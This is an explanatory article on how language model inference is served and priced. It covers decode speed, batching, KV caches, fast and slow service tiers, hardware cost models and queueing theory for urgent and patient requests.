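# Fast, Standard and Background AI Inference: Trading Waiting Time, Cost and Output Quality

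## How a language model request is served

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Billions of fixed numbers, called weights, hold what it learned in training, and *inference* means running the trained model to answer a request. Text enters and leaves the model as *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of a word, and providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic bill by the token. Inference runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which cost the provider about the same per hour whether they process one request or a hundred. A provider can use these chips to answer a few customers very quickly, or share them among many customers and answer each more slowly and at lower cost. Providers now sell both options for the same model at different prices.

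### From the queue to the last token

A request to a typical server passes through four states: pending, prefilling, decoding and finished. These names come from Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture*, the manual for a widely used serving library.

A request waits in a queue until the machine has enough free memory and can process more tokens in the next computing step. Hugging Face's scheduler checks both conditions, and once less than 20% of the memory blocks are free, it holds back new requests and lets running ones finish.

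In *prefill*, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. For each token it computes keys and values, which are numbers it uses to determine which earlier tokens are relevant to later ones. The server stores these numbers in the *KV cache* so the model does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic and can take seconds for a long prompt.

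In *decode*, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes little arithmetic, but the chip must fetch all the weights and the request's entire KV cache from memory to produce it. Memory speed therefore limits the speed of decode, as Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, a guide to one of the main open-source serving programs.

The KV cache takes up a lot of memory. *Stream2LLM (2026)* gives its size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the 2 counts one key and one value. Llama-2-70B, a public model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 two-byte numbers per head, needs 327,680 bytes per token. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, used this figure as a stand-in for Microsoft's confidential models when they studied its office products. In their records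 of a deep research tool, the median conversation had grown to 68,118 tokens by its thirtieth model call. At 327,680 bytes per token, its cache would take about 22 GB. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, enough for three such caches before counting the model's weights.

A server can also keep a KV cache after a request has finished. If a later request begins with the same text, the server reuses the cache for that text and runs prefill only on the rest. This is called a *prompt cache*, and providers bill the reused tokens at a lower rate. It shortens prefill but not decode. The match must start at the first token, so a change near the start of a prompt loses the savings on everything after it.

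### Sharing the machine

Decoding one request at a time would waste the chip's capacity, because the chip would fetch all the weights to produce a single token. Servers therefore process many requests together in each step, and the number of requests is the *batch size*. Older systems ran a fixed batch until its slowest request finished. Under continuous batching, the scheduler updates the batch at every step, removing finished requests and adding waiting ones. Ramani and Tantawi (2026) credit this method to Yu and colleagues in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*. A very long prompt can still delay the next token for the other requests, so many servers split prefill into chunks and run them between decode steps. Others use *disaggregation*, running prefill and decode on separate groups of machines.

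Ramani and Tantawi write the length of one step as

T(X) = α + Xδ

where α is the fixed time that any step takes, X is the number of requests in the batch and δ is the time that each request adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 10 milliseconds and δ is half a millisecond. A request alone on the machine gets a token every 10.5 milliseconds, or 95 per second, and 95 per second is also all that the machine produces. With 20 requests the step takes 20 milliseconds. Each user now gets 50 tokens per second, and the machine produces 1,000.

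The 50 is the *output speed*, the tokens per second that one user receives, also called interactivity in benchmarks. The 1,000 is the *throughput*, the tokens per second that the machine produces for all users. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) compare the choice to one between a racing car and a city bus, which is slower but splits its cost among many passengers. *Utilisation* is the share of a machine's capacity doing useful work, and it falls when traffic falls. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured utilisation of 74.8% in weekday daytime and 61.4% on weekday nights on a Chinese agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs.

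Providers commonly set a *latency target*, a promised or intended limit on waiting time that engineers call a service-level objective. The target caps the batch size, which in turn limits throughput.

### The formula for total time

*Time to first token* is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. It contains the queue wait and the prefill, plus one decode step that is usually too short to matter. The whole answer then takes

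total time = queue wait + prefill time + output tokens ÷ output speed

or, since the first two terms make up the time to first token,

total time = time to first token + output tokens ÷ output speed.

Some measurements of time to first token start only when the server admits the request, so the queue wait has to be added. Others already include the queue wait, and adding it again would count it twice.

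Decoding a 2,000-token answer takes 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second, 16 seconds at 125, and about 2.7 seconds at 750. These speeds are realistic. The first is close to the median of 46.8 tokens per second that *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including the wait for the first token. The second is 2.5 times the first, which is the maximum speedup given in Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to their more expensive classes of service, both titled *Fast mode*. The third is the maximum speed given in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) for a service that runs on Cerebras chips.

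The time to first token reduces these gains. If the first token takes 3 seconds to arrive, the totals become 43, 19 and 5.7 seconds, so a fifteenfold rise in output speed delivers the full answer only 7.6 times sooner. Output speed matters little for a 50-token reply, because decoding takes one second even at the slowest of the three rates. Anthropic's guide states that its fast mode is aimed at output speed, not time to first token, so it helps most with long answers.

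### Agents, and how jobs differ

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a web search or a command that runs a test suite, until a task is done. Each call needs the results of the one before, so the waits add up:

total time = sum over all calls of (time to first token + output tokens ÷ output speed) + time spent in tools.

Some agents also start helpers that work in parallel, and this parallel work takes as long as its slowest branch. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports that 44% of the coding sessions used to build its test traffic include such helpers.

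Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On average, a developer's request led to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls and took 4.3 minutes, with 1.7 minutes spent on the model and 2.5 on the tools. If all the model's work ran 2.5 times faster, it would take 0.7 minutes and the whole request about 3.2, a saving of roughly a quarter. Even if the model took no time at all, the tools would still take 2.5 minutes.

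The average is misleading, though, because a few slow tools dominate it. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time was 0.3 seconds, so nearly all the waiting in an ordinary small request is for the model. Much of that waiting comes before the first token. A median Codex call took an estimated 3.1 seconds to produce the first token, then about 3 seconds to decode 184 tokens at about 61 per second. Multiplying the output speed by 2.5 would cut such a call from about 6.1 seconds to 4.3.

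Outside coding, the split between model time and tool time varies more. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten agent applications whose tasks lasted from seconds to several hours. In five of the ten, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. In one application that runs machine-learning experiments, the experiments took 90% of the time.

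The table compares four common jobs. The token figures for chat and bulk work come from *The Storage View Of KV Cache (2026)*, which compares traffic records from many services. The bulk figure covers business customers' automated requests in general, which are the closest measured match to labelling.

| Job | Model calls | Tokens | Who is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.5 per user message (Arya and colleagues) | about 1,400 in per call (*The Storage View Of KV Cache*) | a person watching the screen |
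| Coding agent | 8.8 per user request (Zhu and colleagues) | median 119,000 from the prompt cache, 875 new, 214 out per call | a developer, who may watch or leave |
| Deep research | 9.4 per user message (Arya and colleagues) | median context of 10,000 at the first call, 68,000 at the thirtieth | a person who expects to come back later |
| Bulk labelling | one per item | about 900 in per call (*The Storage View Of KV Cache*), a few out | nobody, until the whole batch is due |

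How much speed matters depends on the last column. An *urgent request* is one the provider must answer at once, and a *patient request* is one it can delay or interrupt. *Preemption* is interrupting a patient request to make room for an urgent one. For bulk labelling, throughput matters and the total-time formula barely does, because no item depends on another. A hundred thousand texts at two seconds each would take 56 hours one after another, but little more than three minutes with a thousand in progress at once.

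An agent's work can wait too, but the delays add up when each call needs the result of the one before. Nine such calls that each wait up to a day for a place could take nine days. The same kind of job can also be urgent in the afternoon but able to wait overnight. Zheng and colleagues found that automation started 35.8% of the tasks on their platform. This suggests that a good deal of the work could wait, although the records don't show how long each task's owner would have waited.

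### Service tier, reasoning effort and model

Three settings change how long an answer takes and what it costs, and users often confuse them.

A *service tier* is a class of processing for the same model with its own price, speed and reliability. The *standard tier* processes requests immediately at the ordinary price, while the *fast* and *ultrafast tiers* are more expensive and have higher output speeds. The flex and batch tiers cost less. The *flex tier* accepts requests in the ordinary way but may be slow or refuse them, and the *batch tier* accepts a file of requests and returns the results later, usually within 24 hours. In the formula, the tier changes the output speed or the queue wait but not the number of tokens. Requests do not always run on the tier the customer asked for. OpenAI may move fast requests to standard speed, at the standard price, when a customer's traffic rises too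 quickly, and the response shows which tier it used.

*Reasoning effort* is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, which changes the number of tokens it generates. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max, and notes that the setting is a signal to the model, not a strict budget. It also affects tool use, so an agent makes fewer calls at low effort. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, gives an example of a prompt that produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low. At that ratio, a 2,000-token job grows to 14,000 tokens, which take 112 seconds to decode even at 125 tokens per second. The same job at low effort and ordinary speed takes 40 seconds. A user who pays for the fast tier and raises the effort at the same time may well wait longer than before.

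Choosing a smaller model means using different weights, which changes the model's knowledge and abilities, its price per token and usually its speed. It can also change the token count, since a small model may need more attempts at a hard task. When an answer is wrong, Hallie, who works at Anthropic, suggests raising the effort if the model skipped a file or did not run the tests, and moving to a larger model if it had everything it needed, clearly attempted the task and still failed. Switching to a faster tier does not fix either problem.

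Both companies describe their fast tiers as the same model run faster, and Anthropic states that the model's intelligence does not change. Whether that holds depends on *fidelity*, which is how closely a served output matches what the full reference model would have produced.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Cost and queueing models explain why a trade-off exists and estimate its size under their assumptions. Ramani and Tantawi, for example, assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and they warn that real, burstier traffic waits longer. Hardware benchmarks measure speed and throughput under controlled conditions, but not the quality of the answers. SemiAnalysis replays agent traffic with synthetic text, so nobody can check whether the code was right. Traffic records capture real demand, but only one provider's. Scheduling trials measure a gain against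 a baseline the researchers chose. Price lists show what buyers pay, but not the provider's cost. Laboratory tests can trace a loss of quality to one speed-up, while a live service may combine several. Outside audits test the live service, but they can rarely identify the cause of a change. Experiments with longer reasoning rely on tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Reports from working teams are closest to everyday use, but they seldom have a control group.

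## Cost models of fast and slow serving

A provider's cost per token depends on how long its chips spend on each decode step and on how many requests share that step. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates this cost from a language model's architecture and a chip's specifications. It tries many batch sizes and numbers of chips, and keeps the cheapest arrangement for each output speed. These arrangements form a *frontier*, a curve along which a provider can go faster only by paying more per token. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil wrote the paper, also published a shorter summary under the same title. It divides the time of a step into arithmetic, memory reads, data transfers between chips, and fixed delays that occur however little data the chips exchange.

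### One chip and the critical batch size

The simplest case has one chip, short prompts and a model that uses all its weights for every token. In each decode step the chip reads the weights from memory and, at the same time, multiplies with them for every request in the batch. The step lasts as long as the slower of the two jobs:

time per token = max( pN ÷ M , 2Nb ÷ C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, M the bytes per second that the chip can read from memory, b the batch size and C the chip's arithmetic operations per second. The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per weight. The reading time is the same for any batch, while the arithmetic time grows with it. They are equal at the *critical batch size*:

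b* = pC ÷ 2M

N cancels out, so a large dense model and a small one have the same critical batch size on the same chip.

Erdil's figures for the Nvidia H100 are 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, 3.3 TB per second of memory bandwidth, and a rent of $2 an hour. The first two give a critical batch size of 303. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. The formula gives the following results for this model.

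| Batch size | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Output speed per user | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0.14 ms | 23.6 tokens/s | $23.57 |
| 30 | 42.4 ms | 4.2 ms | 23.6 tokens/s | $0.79 |
| 303 | 42.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 23.6 tokens/s | $0.08 |
| 606 | 42.4 ms | 84.8 ms | 11.8 tokens/s | $0.08 |

At a tenth of the critical batch size, each token costs ten times as much and no user gets an answer sooner. The chip finishes its arithmetic in 4 ms, then sits idle for 38 ms while the rest of the weights load. The provider pays for the same 42 ms either way but spreads the cost over a tenth as many tokens. Above the critical size, users wait longer and the provider saves nothing, so Erdil advises sending the extra requests to another machine.

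The example is idealised, because 140 GB of weights does not fit into an H100's 80 GB of memory. Splitting the weights evenly across two chips would halve both times without changing the critical batch size or the cost per token. Real chips also run slower than specified. Erdil later assumes that they sustain 70% of the stated arithmetic speed and 75% of the memory speed, which raises the lowest possible cost from $0.08 to $0.11.

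Measured costs fall as batches grow, as this formula predicts, but the formula is too simple to give the size of the fall. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the cost per output token of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell by a factor of 126.7 on one H100 between a batch size of one and continuous batching. The formula allows a factor of up to 303. All the requests in that test were ready at the start, which is the best case for batching. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a smaller saving that Zhuang and colleagues measured on Nvidia A800 chips, where the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. If each step consisted only of reading weights, the cost would have fallen by a factor of six. Each step must therefore have taken about 2.3 times as long with 48 requests, so users in the smaller batch got their tokens faster.

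Each request therefore adds some time to the step even well below the critical size. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, found the same when they fitted timings of Llama 3 70B on machines with eight chips. Their decode time per token is

d + eB + fBx

where B is the batch size, x the prompt length, d the time to load the weights, and e and f the time that each request and its stored prompt add. This has the shape of Ramani and Tantawi's α + Xδ from the previous section, with the prompt length made explicit. Small batches do buy some speed, then, and the reasons are the two things that the one-chip case leaves out: the network between chips and the KV cache.

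### Many chips

A provider can split the weights across n chips so that each one reads and multiplies only its share. The chips then have to add up their partial results, an operation called an *all-reduce*, and none of them can continue until it finishes. In a model with 80 layers and four all-reduces per layer, this happens 320 times per token. Erdil first gives the network unlimited capacity but a delay of one microsecond for each hop from chip to chip. About √n chips take part in each all-reduce, and the results travel round the ring of chips twice:

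time per token = 4 × layers × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + max( pN ÷ M , 2Nb ÷ C ) ÷ n

As the provider adds chips, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so adding chips beyond some number makes the answer slower, however much is spent. For Llama 3 70B at the critical batch size, the equation works out as follows.

| Chips | Network delay | Reading the weights | Output speed per user | Chip cost per million tokens |
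|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 21.2 ms | 47 tokens/s | $0.08 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 tokens/s | $0.09 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 tokens/s | $0.20 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 194 tokens/s | $0.60 |

The fastest arrangement uses 26 chips, which spend most of the step waiting for one another, and it costs 2.6 times the minimum. Erdil's approximation for large numbers of chips gives a ratio of three for any dense model, so top speed is cheap in this toy version. Eight chips reach two thirds of the top speed for about a fifth more than the minimum cost.

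No provider sells speed on such terms, and Erdil attributes the difference to the network's limited capacity. An all-reduce carries numbers for every request in the batch, so its transfer time grows in proportion to the batch size. With 100 requests per chip and 10,000 numbers per request, the transfer adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce on a machine with eight H100s. Over 320 all-reduces that comes to 5 ms per token, more than the whole step took in the 26-chip arrangement. The provider can shorten the transfers by running a smaller batch, but below the critical size this leaves the arithmetic units idle, because each weight that a chip reads serves fewer requests. This is the main reason speed is expensive in the full model.

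Fixed delays limit how fast a model can generate tokens. The full cost model adds 6.8 microseconds to start each all-reduce and 4 microseconds to start each calculation, and assumes that neither can overlap with other work. On one eight-chip machine, these delays and the hops take about 4.2 ms per token for an 80-layer model, not counting the time to read the weights. Even with infinitely fast memory, the machine could not generate more than 240 tokens per second. Adding machines doesn't help much, since each chip can receive 450 GB per second from chips in the same machine but only 50 GB per second from chips in another.

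Erdil cites an argument by Jacob Steinhardt (2022) that, without these delays, a provider could quadruple the speed for each doubling of the cost per token by splitting each matrix multiplication along all three of its dimensions.

### How buyers value speed

A frontier gives the price of every speed but not the speed that a provider will sell. To choose a point on it, Erdil assumes that the value of a token to a buyer rises with a power of its speed, and that buyers maximise

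(tokens per second)^α ÷ price per million tokens

With an exponent of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. Erdil chose about 3 because it made the cost model fit the speeds and prices published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests providers. The paper's text and one of its tables use 3, but two other tables use 4, and the results in the next table come from the version with 4. All three language models have 8-bit weights and use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.

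| Model | Highest speed (chips) | Speed buyers choose | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 tokens/s (24) | 107 tokens/s | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 tokens/s (48) | 61 tokens/s | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 tokens/s (14) | 116 tokens/s | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

All three batches are smaller than the batch of 303 in the one-chip case, and the Llama 3.1 405B batch is about a fifth of that size.

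The exponent affects which offer buyers choose, though the paper's two tables don't isolate its effect. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, buyers choose 69 tokens per second at $0.52 in the table with exponent 3, and 83 tokens per second at $0.70 in the table with exponent 4. But the second offer also scores higher under exponent 3, so a buyer with access to both would never choose the first. The tables must therefore differ in some setting besides the exponent.

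Recent prices allow a rough check on the size of the exponent. In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, an April 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast lecture by Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, the host described fast modes that cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. By Erdil's formula, a buyer gains from that offer if the exponent is above about 1.96. At an exponent of 3, the faster token would be worth 15.6 times as much, so nearly everybody should buy it.

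The larger weakness is that all buyers share one exponent. In equilibrium, every provider would then sell each model at a single speed and have no reason to offer service tiers. McDougall and Sankaralingam let the exponent vary by buyer. In their formula, the value of an answer depends on the gap between the longest wait the buyer can tolerate and the actual wait, raised to that exponent. Saving a second is worth much more to a buyer close to this deadline than to one far from it. Erdil's formula has no deadline, and the value of more speed rises without limit.

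### Model size, and the comparison with providers

The toy version also yields a rule about size. For a large dense model, the shortest possible time per token is roughly

3 × (4 × layers × hop delay)^(2/3) × (pN ÷ M)^(1/3)

In a well-known series of dense models, the number of layers grew roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights. The exponents combine to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2, so the highest speed falls with the square root of model size, and a model four times as large runs at half the speed. The exponent of 1/3 also means that speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes the answer about 26% faster.

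Erdil compared the rule with measurements that Pope and colleagues made at Google in 2022 on three versions of the PaLM model. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had best times per token of 4, 13 and 32 ms. Scaling the smallest model's time by the square root of the number of weights predicts 11 and 33 ms for the other two. The rule also fits speeds on rented Nvidia chips reasonably well. In the April 2024 data from Artificial Analysis, the provider Fireworks served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. The rule therefore predicts 135 for the 70B model, and Fireworks reached about 150. Groq, which designs its own chips, has up to 80 TB per second of memory bandwidth per chip, 24 times the H100's figure. The cube root of 24 gives a predicted speedup of 2.9, and Groq was two to three times faster than the fastest provider on Nvidia chips.

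These are good results for such a simple formula, but they test the ratios between speeds more than the speeds themselves. The toy model's maximum speed for Llama 3 8B is 966 tokens per second, 2.4 times the speed Fireworks delivered, and Erdil acknowledges that the omitted effects may roughly cancel out.

Without speculative decoding, the full model's frontier for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits is slower and more expensive than what the leading provider was selling. Erdil concluded that the provider must have been using speculative decoding or something like it, and the data point fits once the model includes it. That is plausible, but Erdil concedes in a footnote that better communication software than Nvidia's standard library would have produced the same mismatch. Erdil also writes that the model predicts many facts without adjustment to the data. The equations support this, but the exponent was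 adjusted, so the model does not independently predict the speeds that buyers choose. The cost comparison is looser still, because Artificial Analysis records prices, which include an unknown profit.

### Long prompts

So far the prompts have been short enough to ignore the KV cache. A long prompt raises the cost of each request, because every request has to read its own cache and batching can't spread that cost. *SnowballCost* (2026) also separates the memory traffic of a decode step into one weight read shared by the whole batch and a cache read for each request. Long answers raise the cost too, since the cache grows as the model writes and the total traffic from reading it grows with the square of the answer's length.

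Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights that occupies 244 GB. Its cache takes about 360 KB per token, so with a prompt of 100,000 tokens the chips must read 36 GB for each output token. A million output tokens require 36 million GB of reads, which take an H100 about three hours at 3.3 TB per second and cost $6.06 at $2 an hour. A larger batch does not lower this cost. The arithmetic alone would cost about $0.14 at the chip's full stated speed, so the long prompt raises the lowest possible cost more than fortyfold.

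Adding the weight reads, which the batch does share, gives

chip cost per million tokens ≈ $41 ÷ b + $6.06

At a batch size of 7, the two parts of the cost are nearly equal and the total is about $12. The total falls to about $7.50 at a batch size of 28 and about $6.50 at 100. Beyond a few dozen requests, a provider saves almost nothing by making users wait for a larger batch.

Smaller batches, however, now make generation much faster. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for 28 such requests, and reading the weights and caches takes them about 24 ms per step, or 42 tokens per second per user. With 7 requests, the step takes 9.4 ms, or 106 tokens per second per user. Users get their tokens 2.5 times as fast, and the provider pays 1.6 times as much per token. Network delays, which this estimate leaves out, would reduce the speedup.

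Agents usually send long prompts. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median call reused 119,000 tokens from the prompt cache. The cost of cache reads depends on the model's design. In Mistral Large 2, 12 attention heads already share each set of keys and values, which makes its cache 12 times smaller. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 KB per token, which brings the $6.06 down to about $1 but requires more arithmetic. Erdil calculates that for such models the arithmetic can become the limit at prompts as short as 10,000 tokens.

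Leading commercial models may have shrunk the cache much further. In Pope's lecture, the host noted that Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens, and Pope took this to be roughly the length at which memory reads start to take longer than arithmetic. Assuming 100 billion active weights, Pope estimated a cache of about 1.7 KB per token, some 200 times smaller than Mistral Large 2's. The estimate relies on a guessed model size and assumes that price increases reflect costs. Pope thought it plausible but perhaps a little small. If it is even roughly right, the $6 figure applies to open models of 2024 and is a poor guide to today's commercial ones.

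### Sparse models and newer chips

Most large models are now *mixtures of experts*. They divide part of their weights into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts and uses 8 of them per token. A small batch then needs only some of the weights in each step. If each token picks its experts at random, and s is the ratio of all experts to those in use, the share of experts that the chips have to read is

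1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For DeepSeek-V3, s is 32, so a batch of 10 touches 27% of the experts and a batch of 100 touches 96%. The rule that shrinking a batch below the critical size brings no more speed therefore fails for sparse models. This is how Erdil's highest speed for DeepSeek-V3, which assumes a batch of one, can exceed the highest speed for the much smaller Llama 3 70B. The formula does not account for some experts being used more often than others. *The Price of Precision* (2026) uses the same formula in a cost model fitted to measured serving times.

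Sparsity also raises the critical batch size, because the chips read all the weights but calculate with few of them. Pope multiplies the dense case's batch of about 300 by the ratio of total to active weights, taken as 8, and gets 2,000 to 3,000 simultaneous requests. The weight counts that Pope gave for DeepSeek-V3 in the same lecture, 700 billion in total and 37 billion active, imply a ratio of 19 and a batch of about 5,700. Either way, only a provider with heavy traffic can fill the batch. Pope estimates the traffic for a single system at 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of what Google had reported for Gemini.

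Sparse models also depend heavily on the network, since tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts. In Pope's example, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100), links between racks are about eight times slower than links within one, which limits how widely a provider can spread a layer. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) modelled DeepSeek-V3 on 64 and 256 chips, with estimates within 10% of measurements on real machines. It measured a starting delay of 5.9 microseconds for communication between H100s in one machine, close to the 6.8 that Erdil took from Nvidia's code. With short prompts and a limit of 20 ms per token or less, tripling the network's bandwidth made almost no difference, because small batches have little data to send. The extra bandwidth helped only when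 the limit was relaxed, so a provider of a fast tier gains little speed from it. Cheaper networks without switches gave 21% to 56% more throughput per dollar.

Shorter synchronisation delays would allow higher speeds. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, uses an equation like Erdil's, which adds a synchronisation delay to the larger of arithmetic time and memory time. With 128 chips and prompts of 4,000 tokens, it predicts about 2,100 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B and 660 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 189 and 215 in Erdil's paper. The study assumes slightly faster chips, but the gap is mainly due to its assumption of at most 1.5 microseconds of delay per synchronisation and no software overhead. For Llama 3 70B, these delays total about 0.4 ms per token, compared with 4.2 ms for Erdil's fixed delays. Because the study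 examines physical limits, its speeds are targets for engineers and don't describe current services.

In this study too, the last gains in speed greatly reduce efficiency. Llama 3 70B runs at 2,059 tokens per second when the system serves a single user. Slowing it by 7%, to 1,913, yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt, because each read of the weights then serves many users. The gain is smaller with long prompts. The study also covers wafer-sized chips, such as those Cerebras makes, which keep the weights in very fast on-chip memory. With short prompts, these chips run Llama 3 70B at 1.6 times the speed of the other designs, and at that speed they produce at least ten times as many tokens per watt. At ordinary speeds they are nearly ten times less efficient, so they suit little besides an ultrafast tier.

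Newer general-purpose chips bring smaller improvements. Across Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100, Erdil finds that speed rose about 25% per generation at the same cost per token. By McDougall and Sankaralingam's fit, the B200, a Blackwell chip, loads the weights in 32% less time than the H100, but its rental price in February 2026 was 1.66 times as high. For very small batches, where loading the weights takes most of the time, tokens therefore arrive about 1.5 times as fast and cost about 13% more.

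### How much a slow tier could save

The same models can estimate how much cheaper slow serving could be, but Pope and Erdil reach different answers. Pope did not think a "slow mode" could be much cheaper than the standard service. At a well-chosen batch size, requests already share the weight reads, and the remaining work is arithmetic and cache reads, which must be done separately for each request. Pope adds that a chip can read its entire memory once in a step of about 20 ms, and that a longer step would only let it read the same data again.

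In Erdil's model, standard service is further above the cost floor. Buyers choose to pay $0.52 for a million tokens from Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, nearly five times the $0.11 that the arithmetic costs, so users who accept a slow answer to a short prompt could in principle save a good deal. The two models agree for long prompts, because requests in a larger batch can't share cache reads. Which model is more accurate for short prompts depends on how far below the critical batch size providers run their standard tiers, which they rarely publish.

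Nearly all these calculations also assume that requests always fill the chosen batch. Pope compares serving to a train that leaves every 20 ms whether or not it is full. When traffic drops at night, the provider still pays for the unused capacity, and the cost formulas of Erdil, Pope, and Davies and colleagues do not include this cost.

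## Queueing and pricing theory on the value of waiting

Keeping machines fully busy makes customers wait, so a provider that wants short waits must leave machines idle part of the time. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, quantifies this tradeoff. The provider can largely avoid it with customers who don't mind waiting, so it can afford to charge them less.

### Waiting time on a busy machine

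The simplest model has one machine that handles one request at a time. Requests arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate, and the work they need also varies at random. Theorists call this the M/M/1 queue. The average time a request spends in the system, waiting included, is

time in system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

where the service time is the average time a request would take on an empty machine. If that is 10 seconds, a request takes 20 seconds on average at 50% load, 100 at 90% and 200 at 95%. The last five points of load add more delay than the forty before them.

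If requests arrived at even intervals and all took equally long, none would wait at any load below 100%. When arrivals are random, requests sometimes bunch up, and the machine's earlier idle time can't be used to serve them. A busier machine also has fewer quiet spells in which to clear a backlog. Uneven job lengths add to the delay because one long job holds up everything behind it. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (Mitzenmacher and Shahout, 2025) gives figures for two kinds of traffic with the same average job length, served in order of arrival.

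| Utilisation | Time in system, moderately varied jobs | Time in system, a few very long jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × service time | 4 × service time |
| 90% | 10 × service time | 29 × service time |
| 95% | 20 × service time | 58 × service time |

### Letting urgent requests interrupt

Suppose the machine may interrupt a patient request whenever an urgent one arrives, and later resume it where it stopped. Urgent requests then wait only for one another. TU Eindhoven's *The M/M/1 system with priorities* derives the average times:

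urgent: service time ÷ (1 − urgent load)

patient: service time ÷ [(1 − urgent load) × (1 − total load)]

If urgent requests use 60% of a machine's capacity and non-urgent requests use 35%, the machine is 95% busy. When urgent requests have priority, they take 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times their service time, while non-urgent requests take 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.05) = 50 times theirs. Without priority, every request would take 20 times its service time. The average over all requests is 20 times in both cases, so priority moves waiting from urgent to non-urgent requests without reducing the total.

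With 10-second jobs, urgent customers get their answers in 25 seconds and patient ones in a little over eight minutes, which hardly matters to a customer who has agreed to wait until tomorrow. Without the patient work, the machine would be only 60% busy and urgent customers would wait just as long. The patient work therefore raises the machine's output by 58% without delaying urgent customers. If the machine can put urgent requests at the head of the queue but cannot interrupt a running job, urgent customers get their answers in about 3.4 times the job length and patient ones in about 48.5 times.

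### Where the simple queue fails for language models

Waits are much shorter on a language model server because it handles many requests at once. On a machine with 20 places that are 95% full on average, one place soon comes free. The standard formula for several servers therefore gives a total time, waiting and being served, of about 1.8 times the service time, compared with 20 times for a server that handles one request at a time. A large provider that pools its traffic over many machines can therefore run them quite full without long random waits.

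Second, patient requests can now slow urgent ones. In Ramani and Tantawi's step-time formula, with the same invented numbers as before (10 milliseconds fixed and half a millisecond per request), a batch of 12 urgent requests takes 16 milliseconds per token. Adding seven patient requests raises this to 19.5 milliseconds, so the urgent customers' output slows by about a fifth.

Interrupting a request also adds overhead, because the server has to do something with its KV cache. Mitzenmacher and Shahout list three options: keep the cache in the chip's memory, where it takes up space; delete it and compute it again later; or move it to the host computer's slower memory and back. In the 60/35 example, a patient request is interrupted 0.6 times on average. If each interruption added repeated work equal to a quarter of a service time, the total load would pass 100% and the patient queue would grow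 without end. *Queuing for Inference* (Ni and Tripathi, 2026) models the overhead as proportional to the memory that the request has filled. It shows that the rule that minimises average time when interruptions have no overhead can waste a great deal of capacity when they do, and it proposes interrupting only at a few set points. Other work leaves the overhead out, including *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026), which assumes that a server can swap caches to the host computer at no additional overhead.

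Ni and Tripathi also model a request that slows down once its cache outgrows the memory. In one example, it slows to 30% of normal speed, and by their formula the machine can sustain about 39% less traffic than in the classical queueing model. Their model handles one request at a time, so the 39% illustrates the mechanism and doesn't estimate the loss on a real server.

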